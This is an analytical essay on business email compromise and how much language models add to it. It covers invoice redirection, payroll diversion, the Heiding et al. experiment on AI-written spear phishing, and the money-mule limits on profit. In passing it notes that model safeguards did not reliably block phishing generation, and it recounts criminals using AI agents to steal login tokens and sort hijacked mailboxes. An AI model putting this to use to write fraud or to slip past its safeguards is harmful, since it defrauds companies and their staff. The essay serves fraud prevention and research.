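# AI-automated fraud that imitates company routines: how much language models add and which procedures stop it

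## How a fraudulent request passes for ordinary work

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which a forged or hijacked business message leads someone to send money or data to a criminal. The message usually looks like routine correspondence, such as a supplier giving new bank details, an executive ordering a payment, or an employee asking for wages to be sent to a different account. The criminal does not need access to the company's payment system, because the company's staff send the money themselves. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put reported BEC losses at $3 billion for 2025, more than for any other internet crime except investment fraud.

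The fraud is older than the AI systems that now assist it. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) has figures going back to October 2013 and describes the targets as people who "perform legitimate transfer-of-funds requests". Language models are AI systems that produce and interpret text, and with tools they can also search and act. They can now do much of a fraudster's preparation. Voice cloning and deepfake video, which synthesize a particular person's speech or image, can supply the impersonation. How much these systems help depends on what a false request has to get past. In most companies that is accounts payable, the staff and steps by which a company checks and pays what it owes.

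### An honest invoice

Suppose a manufacturer orders 2,000 steel brackets at $25 each, $50,000 in all, from a supplier it has used for years. The purchase follows standard steps. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from the audit office of the US Congress, divides the work into ordering, receiving the goods, receiving the invoice, approving payment and paying.

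A company purchase begins with a purchase order, which fixes the goods, quantity and price. The purchasing officer who issues it checks that the production manager has authority to spend the money and that the price is the agreed one. The officer assumes the supplier is a real business because somebody vetted it years ago.

Two weeks later the brackets arrive. A warehouse clerk counts them, checks for damage and signs a receiving report. The clerk trusts that someone properly ordered the goods and has no part in paying for them.

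The supplier then emails its invoice, and an accounts payable clerk performs a three-way match. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Accounts Payable Guide* (2021), written for local governments, defines this as comparing quantities and price on the purchase order, the receiving document and the invoice. Here all three show 2,000 brackets, and the order and the invoice agree on $25. The clerk also makes sure that nobody has already paid the same invoice. These are good defenses against overbilling and against bills for goods that never came. They do little to establish where the money will go, because a purchase order and a receiving report ordinarily carry no bank account with which to compare the one on the invoice. (GAO's longer list of things to compare adds the description and quality of the goods. The guide leaves out the payment step itself, however, so it is no evidence that agencies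 never checked the account later on.)

The account number comes from the supplier record, which stores a supplier's details. In *Protect your vendor master file from fraudsters* (2023), the Washington auditors suggest vetting a new supplier by checking its tax form, its license or registration, or a credit report. They also want someone other than the payables clerks to add suppliers and edit their details. But once the record exists, the clerk who processes an invoice relies on it.

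Next the invoice goes to a manager whose approval limit covers $50,000. The manager confirms that the department ordered the brackets, that they arrived, and that the amount is right. According to GAO, US federal officials who authorize payments must also determine that the law permits the payment and that funds are available, and some can be personally liable for mistakes. Even so, the approver mostly sees a familiar name beside an expected amount. The account number may be on the same screen, but a manager has no particular reason to know the correct one.

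The last step is the payment run, in which the company pays a batch of invoices, often weekly or monthly. A supervisor approves the list of scheduled payments and, after the run, checks it against the payments made to catch any changes. The bank sends $50,000 to the account in the supplier record.

By design, several people have now handled one purchase. The University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual* forbids any one employee to issue the order, match the paperwork and authorize the payment. This separation of duties makes it hard for a dishonest employee to invent a supplier and pay it, but it also means each person vouches for one part and relies on colleagues for the rest. Nobody checks whether the account still belongs to the supplier unless the company has explicitly assigned someone to do so.

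### The same invoice after a forged change of bank details

Suppose that, while the brackets are in transit, an email arrives in the name of the supplier's finance office with details of a new bank account. A payables clerk passes it to the colleague who maintains supplier records. Suppliers sometimes change banks, and this colleague handles such requests regularly. The colleague sees that the details are complete and that the supplier is on file, and enters the new number.

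The rest of the purchase is normal. The purchasing officer issued a genuine order, and the warehouse clerk counts the brackets that arrive. The three-way match succeeds because the real supplier has sent an invoice for the right sum. The manager approves payment of a debt that the company owes. In the payment run, the supervisor's two lists agree because the false account number was in the record before anyone drew up the first list. The bank then sends the $50,000 to an account that the criminal controls.

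This is invoice redirection, a form of BEC in which a supposed supplier asks for payment to a new bank account. The criminal had to forge only one message, and everything else that made the payment look right was already in the company's own records. The company may not notice for weeks. IC3's *Business E-mail Compromise* (2016) observed that a company may learn of the fraud only when the supplier contacts it about an unpaid invoice. By then the money has often gone through the bank account of a money mule, someone who receives stolen money and passes it on. The *Updated Advisory on Email Compromise Fraud Schemes Targeting Vulnerable Business Processes* (2019) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, warned that victims often cannot cancel or recall such transfers.

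The City of Baltimore lost money in much this way. The Record's *Scammer steals $1.5 million from Baltimore by spoofing city vendor* describes how, in December 2024, a fraudster used the name of a real employee of a city contractor to get into the contractor's account in Workday, the software where the city kept its supplier details. The fraudster then asked several times to change the contractor's bank account, and two city employees approved the change. The city made two payments, one of more than $800,000 and one of $721,000, and discovered the problem only when the recipient's bank reported suspicious activity. The city recovered the $721,000.

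Those employees did not follow the city's written policy. After a similar loss in 2022, the city's finance director had said that staff must now verify bank changes independently with an executive at the supplier. Yet the payables employee who handled the first form never contacted the contractor, and the head of accounts payable later conceded that earlier controls "were not fully institutionalized". The staff followed the routine practiced in the office instead. Researchers who study organizations define an organizational routine as a recurring pattern of action that several people in an organization carry out. The gap between the written and practiced versions matters a good deal for this fraud, because a callback, which means confirming a request by calling a number already on file, works only if staff make the call.

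### No flaw to patch

An attack on software, by contrast, exploits a defect in a program to make the machine do something its designers never intended. For instance, overlong input may spill into memory that it should not reach. The maker can repair the defect, and security software can often recognize the malicious file. The bracket case involved neither a defect nor a malicious file. The accounting program worked as designed when it paid the account in the supplier record, so no update would have prevented the payment.

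*Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (Adjei and Ayivor, 2025), a study of ways to detect BEC, draws the same contrast and adds that a BEC email can be "clean", with no malicious link or attachment for a filter to find. The criminal relies on knowledge rather than a software flaw. FinCEN wrote that the chance of success often depends on how well the criminal knows the victim's normal business processes, and on weaknesses in how the victim authorizes payments and confirms who is asking. A request that arrives in the supplier's usual form a week before a real payment is due is far more dangerous than a well-written one that doesn't match anything the company is doing.

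Many of these frauds begin with a stolen login, so they are not entirely separate from hacking. In 2025 a group that Microsoft tracks as Storm-2657 diverted salaries at US universities by tricking employees into giving up passwords and sign-in codes, then changing the bank details in their payroll profiles. Stealing the logins took some technical skill, but Microsoft said the attacks did not exploit any vulnerability in Workday, the payroll platform involved. Once inside, the criminals used the same function that any employee uses after changing banks.

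### The main variants

Executive impersonation is BEC in which the request seems to come from a senior person in the company. Unlike invoice redirection, which works through the regular payment process, it more often relies on exceptions to that process. There may be no purchase order or delivery to match, only an instruction from someone the employee hesitates to question. IC3's 2016 notice describes a similar scheme in which the fraudster poses as a lawyer on a confidential matter, presses for speed or secrecy, and sometimes makes contact at the end of the working day or week. Companies do have rules for urgent payments. The Washington State Auditor's Office suggests that someone of higher rank approve them, partly to discourage urgent requests. This helps if the approver is not the person being impersonated and actually speaks to that person.

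The balance between these two variants has shifted before. FinCEN's *Manufacturing and Construction Top Targets for Business Email Compromise* (2019) analyzed random samples of the reports that banks file on suspicious transactions. Impersonation of a chief executive or other senior officer fell from 33 percent of sampled incidents in 2017 to 12 percent in 2018, while fraudulent supplier or client invoices rose from 30 to 39 percent. FinCEN thought the likely reason was growing awareness of the executive scheme. The larger sums involved may have been another reason, since the average false-invoice transaction was $125,439, against $50,373 for executive impersonation. These figures predate today's language models by several years and don't show the present mix, but they suggest that criminals change their approach when one routine gets harder to exploit or another pays better.

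Payroll diversion works like invoice redirection but targets wages. Someone posing as an employee asks human resources or payroll to send the next salary to a new account. IC3's *Business Email Compromise The $26 Billion Scam*, from 2019, distinguishes this from breaking into the employee's payroll account and changing the details. It reports 1,053 complaints of the email version between January 2018 and June 2019, with an average loss of $7,904. These losses are small compared with a supplier payment, and an unpaid employee will probably notice sooner than a supplier used to late payment.

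In a help-desk password reset, a criminal seeking access poses as an employee who cannot log in and asks the company's technical support staff to issue a new password or register a new phone for sign-in codes. Locked-out employees make the same request every day, and the help desk exists to get them working again quickly. Because the request often comes by phone and no money moves at that point, the reset is better described as related to BEC than as a form of it. It can give the criminal access to an employee's mailbox, which makes any of the other variants easier.

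### A look-alike address or a hijacked mailbox

A criminal can send the forged bank details from a look-alike address, which may differ from the supplier's real one by a single character. This takes little more than registering a domain name. Mail systems automatically check whether a message really came from the domain it names, but a look-alike can pass because the criminal owns that domain. An attentive reader can still catch the difference. The bigger handicap is having to guess, from outside, which invoices are open, how much they are for and who normally writes to whom.

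A criminal who has taken over a real email account, at the supplier or inside the paying company, no longer has to guess. They can read the invoices, see when payment is due, and reply within an existing conversation under the real sender's name. Adjei and Ayivor note that mail from a compromised supplier account also passes the automatic sender checks. The address is real, so it contains no misspelling to notice. Writing back to ask whether the request is genuine does not help either, because the criminal may be the one who answers.

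Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755* describes a payroll fraud by a group that targeted employees in Canada. The group lured people to a false sign-in page and captured their authenticated sessions, which let it into their mailboxes without another login. It searched the employers' internal sites for material on payroll and human resources, and set a mailbox rule that hid any message containing "direct deposit" or "bank", so the employee never saw the correspondence. It then wrote to HR or finance staff from the employee's own account with a question about direct deposit. In the one case where Microsoft confirmed a loss, the email looked like a colleague's ordinary question, and HR replied with instructions for changing the details. The attacker followed them, signed in to Workday as the employee, and redirected a paycheck.

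### What AI can take over

Language models matter here because most of the work behind a request like this is reading and writing. A model with a search tool can research the target, collecting the names of suppliers, contracts and finance staff from public pages. Criminals did this by hand well before models could. In 2019 FinCEN described schemes against schools, real estate firms and agricultural businesses that drew on public information about their suppliers and contracts. A model can also write the message in the tone of a particular firm or person. Deceptive messages tailored to one person or organization in this way are called spear phishing. A model can translate, so a criminal with poor English, or none, can write to an American payables clerk or a Japanese one. It can answer the clerk's follow-up questions at any hour and carry on many conversations at once. If the criminal already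 controls a hijacked mailbox, the model can sort through thousands of messages for the few about a coming payment.

Adjei and Ayivor argue that models let attackers reword one pretext endlessly, which defeats filters that look for known messages. To test detectors, they had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, generate fraudulent emails across 30 types of business email compromise (BEC). This is fair evidence that such emails have become easy to write, but it doesn't show whether they deceive employees, because the emails were tested only on detection programs.

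Voice cloning extends the imitation to telephone calls, and deepfake video extends it to video meetings. Employees have used both channels to reassure themselves about a doubtful email. Even with these tools, fraudsters still need a bank account to receive the money and someone at the company to make the change or release the payment. There is dispute about the uplift, which is the increase in successful fraud, or the fall in its cost, that would not have happened without AI.

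One view is that language models greatly increase this fraud because they make a convincing, tailored approach cheap enough to try on almost any company. Skeptics hold that AI changes little, since criminals could already write a believable payment request and their real difficulties are getting into mailboxes and moving stolen money. A third view is that the company's own procedures decide the outcome, because an independent check on a change of bank details works equally well against brilliant and clumsy forgeries, and even a clumsy one may succeed without it.

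## The case that language models greatly increase this fraud

People who expect AI to greatly increase this fraud argue that it lowers the cost of labor. A skilled person used to need some time to write to the right clerk about the right supplier in a believable tone, so criminals had to choose between working hard on a few rich targets and sending one crude message to everybody. They no longer have to choose, because a language model can write a different message to each target for a few cents.

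The most detailed version of the argument is in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). It concludes that for criminals with some technical skill, AI-based spear phishing "may quickly become the dominant mode of phishing". Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to try to get a click, a password or a payment. Valdecy Urquiza, the head of the international police organization INTERPOL, speaks more broadly of "the industrialization of fraud" (INTERPOL, 2026).

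### What tailoring costs

The argument can be written as a formula for what a criminal expects to make from a batch of messages:

expected profit = n·p·v·r − n·c − F

Here n is the number of messages, p the chance that a message leads to a payment, and v the amount paid. The criminal keeps a share r after paying money mules and other helpers. Each message costs c to prepare and send, and F covers fixed costs such as building the software.

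In an invented example with no fixed costs, a criminal writes to 10,000 companies and one message in 2,000 succeeds. Five companies pay $50,000 each, and the criminal keeps 30 percent of the total, or $75,000. If tailoring each message by hand costs $50, the batch costs $500,000 and the criminal loses $425,000. At $0.50 a message, the batch costs $5,000 and the criminal makes $70,000. The campaign is profitable whenever a message costs less than $7.50, the average amount the criminal keeps per message sent.

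By the same arithmetic, small firms might become worth attacking. With the same success rate and share kept, a message that costs $50 is profitable only if the payment at stake is above roughly $333,000. At $0.50 per message, the threshold falls to about $3,300, low enough to include dental practices and small builders that pay suppliers a few thousand dollars at a time.

The example overstates AI's advantage in one respect, because criminals could always send a template instead. IC3's average loss from emailed payroll diversion was $7,904 in 2018 and 2019, far below the threshold for hand tailoring, so the criminals must have been spending less than $50 a message or succeeding more often than the example assumes. Suppose a template costs one cent and works a quarter as often as a tailored message. Ten thousand templates would then make a profit of $18,650. AI tailoring would still make nearly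 four times as much, but it would be increasing a modest profit, whereas in the first comparison it turned a heavy loss into a profit. The amount AI adds therefore depends heavily on how much better a tailored message works than a generic one.

### The estimate by Heiding and colleagues

Heiding and colleagues ran an experiment on 101 people recruited around universities. They built a tool that searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email to match. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two 2024 models that much stronger ones have since overtaken. The profiles were accurate and useful 88 percent of the time. Doing the same work by hand for four targets took the researchers about 34 minutes each, while the tool cost about four cents an email. The AI's emails drew clicks from 54 percent of recipients, the same share as an email written by the researchers,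 who are phishing experts.

The researchers also report that the models' safeguards did not reliably prevent this use. This is partly because a good phishing email and a legitimate one may differ only in the sender's intent, so a model that refused to write the first would often refuse the second.

From these results they estimated what an hour of phishing is worth. The expected income from an email is the chance of a click, times the chance that a click leads to money, times the payoff. They then subtracted the running costs and the wage the sender could have earned elsewhere in the same time. Several of the inputs came from outside the experiment:

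- The payoff is $136, an industry estimate of the average take from a successful phish.
- The chance that a click leads to money is borrowed from legitimate marketing, because the researchers found no credible figure for crime. They used 0.6 percent (the rate at which clicks become sales in real estate), 2.35 percent (the median industry) and 7.9 percent (food and beverages).
- The sender's time is worth either $34.55 an hour, the US average wage, or $2.25, a global average.

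The paper allows 30 minutes for an expert's email and one minute for an AI's. The table applies these inputs at the median conversion rate. The last column shows the paper's own results, and the columns before it are calculated from the paper's inputs and rounded.

| Who writes the email | Hourly wage | Cost per email | Expected income per email | Profit per email | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
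| Expert | $34.55 | $17.29 | $1.73 | −$15.55 | −$31.1 |
| Expert | $2.25 | $1.14 | $1.73 | $0.60 | $1.2 |
| AI | $34.55 | $0.63 | $1.72 | $1.10 | $65.7 |
| AI | $2.25 | $0.09 | $1.72 | $1.63 | $98.0 |

The paper's best-known claim is that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns, but it does not show the calculation behind that figure. At the low wage, AI's hourly profit is about 82 times the expert's at the median conversion rate and 36 times at the highest. At the US wage, the expert loses money at every conversion rate, so there is no meaningful multiple.

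Nearly all of the advantage comes from time. An expert's email and an AI's email bring in the same income, but the AI user sends thirty in the time the expert needs for one. At the low wage, AI's profit per email is only about 2.7 times as high. The very large multiples therefore hold only for a criminal who can find suitable targets, and deal with the successes, thirty times as fast as before. AI emails that a person checked and edited drew slightly more clicks, but the editing took 4 minutes 24 seconds per email in the model and cut hourly profit at the low wage from $98.0 to $39.7. Heiding and colleagues write that the value of human skill "reverses once AI is introduced".

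The experts wrote one invitation to join a research project and sent it to their whole group of 24, rather than writing to each person separately. If that text took the 30 minutes, they spent a little over a minute per recipient. With the paper's other inputs unchanged, their hourly profit at the low wage would then be about $80, not far short of the AI's. The researchers reply that a single text worked because everyone in the group had university connections, and that a more varied audience would need many versions. That is a fair point about invoice redirection, where every company has different suppliers. Still, the estimate combines the cost of individual tailoring with the success rate of an email that was only loosely tailored.

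The multiple also depends heavily on the assumed wage. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), used the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, where the final version uses $2.25. At the median conversion rate, the higher wage turns the expert's profit of $1.2 an hour into a loss of $2.0, while the AI's profit only falls from $98.0 to $94.8. The ranking stays the same, but the multiple should not be given much weight, because it is meaningless when the expert makes a loss.

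AI phishing can also be unprofitable, losing $11.2 an hour at the US wage and the lowest conversion rate. Building the tool adds a cost, which the researchers estimate at $16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's time. At the low wage, a criminal would recover that cost after 2,832 targets if clicks convert at the highest rate, 9,878 at the median rate and 45,860 at the lowest.

The payoff is the input that fits BEC worst. Heiding and colleagues call $136 deliberately conservative and say it reflects typical consumer fraud. A larger payoff raises everyone's profit but shrinks the relative advantage of AI on each email. With a $10,000 payoff and the other inputs unchanged, an expert at the US wage would make about $110 per email and an AI user about $126. For someone after a $1.5 million city payment, spending half an hour on the message was always worthwhile. On these numbers, cheaper tailoring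 makes the most difference for thefts that were previously too small to justify the labor.

Finally, the model leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, and the researchers accept that this probably overstates profits. This matters a great deal for invoice redirection, where several steps remain between a clerk's reply and a payment.

### Languages, replies and spelling mistakes

Language models can help fraudsters translate messages as well as write them. According to INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), generative AI has made it easier to start committing fraud. Member countries reported BEC to INTERPOL more often than any other type of fraud, with most reports coming from Europe and from Asia and the Pacific. If the language barrier used to protect a Finnish or Thai payables office from some foreign fraudsters, it now protects that office less. But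 INTERPOL's count includes BEC committed with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether this has happened.

The evidence from Africa is similar. Based on a survey of 36 African countries, INTERPOL links AI to more than half of cybercrime on the continent. *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million*, an article by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, adds that groups based in Africa target victims in Europe and North America with very convincing BEC. But INTERPOL says these groups succeed because banks, telecom companies and police don't share data quickly enough.

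A fraud that continues past the first email also needs someone to answer the victim's replies. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that this need used to limit investment and romance scams. A trained person had to keep up each conversation for weeks in the victim's language, so the number of such people limited how many victims a gang could work on at once. According to the article, generative AI removed that limit.

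BEC exchanges are usually shorter, but they do involve conversation. Microsoft found that in the second quarter of 2026, between 87 and 92 percent of opening BEC emails each month were generic, along the lines of "Are you at your desk?" This is awkward for anyone who thinks tailored openings are the main change, since most criminals evidently don't bother with them. It is better evidence for the argument about replies. If almost anyone can send the opening line, the skilled work begins when a clerk writes back, and a language model can do that work for hundreds of clerks at once. (Sheer volume doesn't require one. Microsoft attributes a June 2026 campaign that reached more than 42,000 organizations in under three hours to ordinary scripting.)

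People have long been advised to look for bad spelling and clumsy grammar. INTERPOL believes that generative AI has made traditional detection methods and public warnings largely ineffective. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, recipients who explained their decisions found the language and layout of the AI emails as trustworthy as those of the expert email. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender.

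It is less clear how much the mistakes ever protected readers. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link accidentally covered the last 25 words of the text, yet 8 of those 11 recipients clicked it. Only one participant mentioned the error. The sample is too small to prove much, but it gives little reason to think that readers relied on visible flaws to protect themselves.

### What an AI company has seen

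AI companies can see some of this misuse directly because criminals use their products. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several accounts of operations it detected and shut down. The latest, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and says that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state groups and individual operators. Anthropic is writing about hacking, but Heiding and colleagues make a very similar argument about phishing.

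Two of its cases are still relevant to BEC because they involve hijacked accounts. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI to research and register domain names, send phishing emails and watch for compromised accounts. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and used AI to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

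In the other case, a criminal broke into a software provider and then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which can open an account without a password, from over 40 corporate customers. The collection took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. The spies wanted military information and the criminal wanted to extort companies, so neither case is a payment fraud, but a BEC gang could use the same kind of access. AI may therefore also be making it easier to get into mailboxes, which skeptics say is the hard part of BEC.

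There is less evidence on payment fraud itself. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) has a section on AI in the fraud business. *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware*, a summary by the market research firm Forrester, lists the uses Anthropic found: building profiles of victims from stolen data, checking stolen credit cards, writing emotionally persuasive scam messages and inventing identities for financial fraud. The list does not include invoice redirection or executive impersonation.

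The nearest parallel in that report may be the North Koreans who use Claude to do remote technology jobs they obtained by fraud. Anthropic (2025) illustrated their dependence on the model with simulated prompts that showed gaps in technical knowledge and difficulties with language and culture. These workers have to pass as ordinary colleagues for months, which is harder than passing as a supplier for one exchange of emails. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable it found, not as typical misuse, so they illustrate what criminals can do with AI but give little indication of how often they do it.

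### Two widely quoted numbers

INTERPOL said in announcing its 2026 assessment that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The assessment takes this figure from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* gives the underlying comparison, in which cryptocurrency scams with visible payments to sellers of AI tools took in $3.2 million per operation and those without such payments took in $719,000.

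These figures are revenues, not profits, and they come from cryptocurrency scams, which mostly involve no payables clerk or supplier record. The comparison also doesn't show that AI caused the higher revenue, since a gang that is already large has more money to spend on AI tools. The Next Web reports that the operations linked to AI made 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89 for the others. They made about nine times as many transfers but only 4.5 times the revenue, so each transfer brought in about half as much. This is consistent with AI helping criminals reach more and smaller victims, but also with a simple difference in the size of the operations.

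In 2024 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. It gave the growth rate as 32 percent a year, but four years of growth at that rate would bring losses to about $37 billion.

The starting figure is the country's fraud loss for 2023, which Satish Lalchand, one of the forecast's authors, gave as $12.5 billion in remarks carried by Equipment Finance News. That matches the FBI's total for internet crime of every kind, whether or not AI was involved. The forecast therefore estimates how large all such fraud might become in a world with generative AI, but readers have often taken it as a forecast of fraud committed with AI. The Daily Hodl (2024), a cryptocurrency news site, reported it that way and gave Deloitte's base case as $30 billion, which would make $40 billion the result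 of a faster scenario.

Deloitte relied largely on expert judgment. Its staff scored each of the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's statistics for exposure to generative AI. They then assigned each type a growth rate under conservative, base and aggressive assumptions about how quickly criminals would adopt the technology. The rates drew on past trends and the views of Deloitte's own fraud specialists. The total therefore reflects those specialists' expectations and is not independent evidence that they were right.

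Part of Deloitte's forecast can already be checked. The FBI's total rose by 33 percent in 2024, to $16.6 billion, almost exactly as Deloitte had predicted. But that total also includes investment scams and much else, and it would have risen for many reasons. A later Deloitte forecast has US losses growing more slowly, by about 16 percent a year, from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028. It uses complaints to the Federal Trade Commission and covers frauds in which victims are tricked into sending the money themselves.

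Deloitte's 2024 forecast started from BEC losses of about $2.7 billion in 2022 and reached $11.5 billion in 2027 under its aggressive scenario. IC3 recorded $3 billion in 2025, so reported losses would have to nearly double in 2026 and again in 2027 to match that scenario.

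## The case that language models change little

Skeptics accept that language models make deceptive messages easier to produce, but they doubt that the difficulty of writing them ever limited this fraud. To steal a supplier payment, a criminal has to know that one is due, which often means getting into an email account first, and has to send the request before the company pays. The criminal also needs a bank account that can receive a large transfer without raising an alarm, and a way to move the money on before anyone recalls it. Writing the email is a small job by comparison, and criminals could already do it well enough.

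Often a template was enough. Microsoft still saw generic opening lines in most BEC emails in the second quarter of 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT became publicly available, which fits the view that language models change little quite well.

### $120 million without a language model

Between 2013 and 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, took more than $120 million from two American technology companies through invoice redirection. He registered a company in Latvia with the same name as an Asian hardware manufacturer that supplied both victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison* (2019). The department did not name the companies, but the news site CyberScoop identifies them as Facebook, which lost $99 million, and Google, which lost $23 million. The supplier was Quanta, a Taiwanese firm that built servers for them. LSM,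 Latvia's public broadcaster, reports that the Latvian Quanta had €1 in share capital and that its founder sold it to Rimasauskas ten days after setting it up.

Rimasauskas opened accounts in the company's name at banks in Latvia and Cyprus. Facebook and Google employees then received emailed instructions, which appeared to come from the real Quanta's staff, to send what their companies owed Quanta to those accounts. Both companies regularly did multimillion-dollar business with Quanta, so large payments were normal, and the name on the receiving accounts matched the supplier's.

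The more elaborate forgeries were for the banks, which might otherwise have questioned such large payments to a tiny company. The banks received false invoices, contracts and letters that appeared to be signed by the victims' executives and bore fake corporate stamps. Rimasauskas quickly wired the money on to accounts in Slovakia, Hungary, Hong Kong and elsewhere. Lithuanian police arrested him in 2017, and in December 2019 a judge in Manhattan sentenced him to five years in prison.

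A language model could have drafted the emails and perhaps the contracts, but the versions he used were good enough to work. It could not have replaced the Latvian company or its bank accounts. But the case is famous because it succeeded on such a scale, and it doesn't show how many similar attempts failed because the email was unconvincing. With millions of dollars at stake, a criminal could also justify spending days on each message, whereas tailoring messages quickly matters most in smaller thefts. The case is good evidence that invoice redirection doesn't need AI, but much weaker evidence about whether AI would produce more of it.

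### The shortage of money mules

In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), two Microsoft researchers, Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, made the best-known argument that something other than deception limits online theft. They asked why criminals who had stolen huge numbers of banking passwords did not empty the accounts.

Their answer begins with Regulation E, a US rule that limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorized transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it promptly. If a password were enough to send money untraceably and irreversibly, dishonest customers could send their savings to a secret second account, report a theft and collect a refund. Since banks survive, they must have made such transfers difficult, both for customers and for thieves with stolen passwords. A thief can move the money, but the bank can usually trace it and take it back.

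A money mule solves this problem for the thief. In an example from the pair's later paper, *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 to the thief through a money-transfer service such as Western Union, which nobody can reverse. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the $9,000 and takes it back from the mule. The mule is now $8,100 out of pocket, exactly what the thief has gained. (If the mule can't pay, a bank is left with the debt.)

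Gangs use up money mules quickly. Florêncio and Herley cite the journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules and found that most handled only one transfer, worth a little under $10,000 to the gang. By contrast, researchers who watched one network of infected computers for ten days found 8,310 banking passwords, a rate of about 303,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, a gang would need some 300,000 mules a year to use them all.

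Florêncio and Herley concluded that a small fall in the number of compromised accounts would not reduce fraud. By the same reasoning, if criminals already have more opportunities to steal than mules to move the money, language models that create more opportunities won't increase the amount they steal.

Florêncio and Herley also point to the price of stolen logins, which sellers offered for 5 percent or less of the money in the account. If logins do sell at that price, whoever empties the account gets at least 95 percent of its value, presumably because emptying it is the hard part. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two researchers had earlier attributed the low prices to the amount of cheating among sellers, and they knew of no published account of anyone observing a completed sale.

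A larger difficulty is that Florêncio and Herley's argument concerns passwords stolen from American consumers, and they say it may not apply elsewhere. *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, a blog post by jabenninghoff (2012), relays Krebs's objection that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which had to bear their own losses. Florêncio and Herley did consider such businesses, supposing that each year criminals robbed 1 percent of the 1.25 million US firms with 10 to 1,000 employees and took $10,000 from each, for an annual total of $125 million. Reported BEC losses in 2025 were 24 times that. BEC is a different crime and hits larger organizations too, but the comparison suggests that criminals have found ways to receive much more than $10,000 at a time.

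BEC also requires a receiving account, though the reasoning about refunds under Regulation E doesn't apply because the company's own staff authorize the transfer. An indictment published by the U.S. Department of Justice describes a group that opened mule accounts with counterfeit utility bills and bank statements. Each account stayed open for a few weeks or months and received one or several wires, typically of $10,000 to $100,000, which the group withdrew mostly in cash. Even criminals who can receive far more may not keep it. In a separate fraud of about $100 million, the department credits a bank's quick action with helping to return more than $74 million to the victim.

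### Profit under a cap

The profit formula from the case for AI assumed that a criminal could collect every payment a victim was willing to make. Let K be the largest number of payments the criminal can receive before banks close the accounts. The formula becomes:

expected profit = min(n·p, K)·v·r − n·c − F

Here min(n·p, K) is the smaller of the number of payments the messages should produce and the number the criminal can receive. In the invented example, the AI-tailored batch brought in five payments and a profit of $70,000. If the accounts can take only two of the five, the criminal's share of the money drops from $75,000 to $30,000 while the messages still cost $5,000, so profit falls to $25,000.

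Sending more messages then only adds to the cost. The table shows the results for different numbers of messages, assuming, as before, that a template costs one cent and works a quarter as often as an AI-tailored message.

| Type of message | Cap on payments | Messages sent | Cost | Expected payments received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-tailored | None | 10,000 | $5,000 | 5 | $70,000 |
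| AI-tailored | 2 | 10,000 | $5,000 | 2 | $25,000 |
| AI-tailored | 2 | 20,000 | $10,000 | 2 | $20,000 |
| AI-tailored | 2 | 4,000 | $2,000 | 2 | $28,000 |
| Template | None | 10,000 | $100 | 1.25 | $18,650 |
| Template | 2 | 16,000 | $160 | 2 | $29,840 |

The cap removes AI tailoring's advantage. With a cap of two, a criminal who sends just enough messages does slightly better with templates. The criminal needs four times as many of them, but they cost almost nothing, and there is no use for the extra victims that tailoring would bring in. (The calculation uses averages. A real criminal would send some spare messages in case of bad luck.)

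This is probably the skeptics' strongest argument, though it holds only if there are 16,000 companies worth writing to and email filters let the templates through. It also treats K as fixed, but K depends on how many accounts the criminal controls and how many payments each can take before a bank freezes it. AI might increase the number of accounts, because recruiting mules also involves deceptive correspondence. Florêncio and Herley describe people answering offers of work from home as a "clearing agent" or "secret shopper" for a supposed foreign firm. It is reasonable to infer from what language models do that they can write such offers and reply to applicants as easily as they can write to a payables clerk, but we can't tell from this how many more mules a gang would get.

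AI may also help criminals open accounts themselves. They once needed a counterfeit utility bill, and may now also need a face that passes an online identity check. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of criminal forums, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found some discussion of using deepfake images and video to verify accounts. This is evidence that offenders are interested, but not that they have opened many accounts this way.

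Even with a fixed K, a criminal who can receive only two payments will want them to be large. In the example, raising the average payment from $50,000 to $100,000 lifts profit under the cap from $25,000 to $55,000. A model that searches a hijacked mailbox for the biggest invoices due next month could therefore be worth much more than one that writes better emails. The espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI to sort stolen data, which is good evidence that AI can do this sort of work, since finding an unpaid invoice is not obviously harder. The Rimasauskas case shows that a few accounts can be enough if the payments are very large.

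### What offenders do with AI

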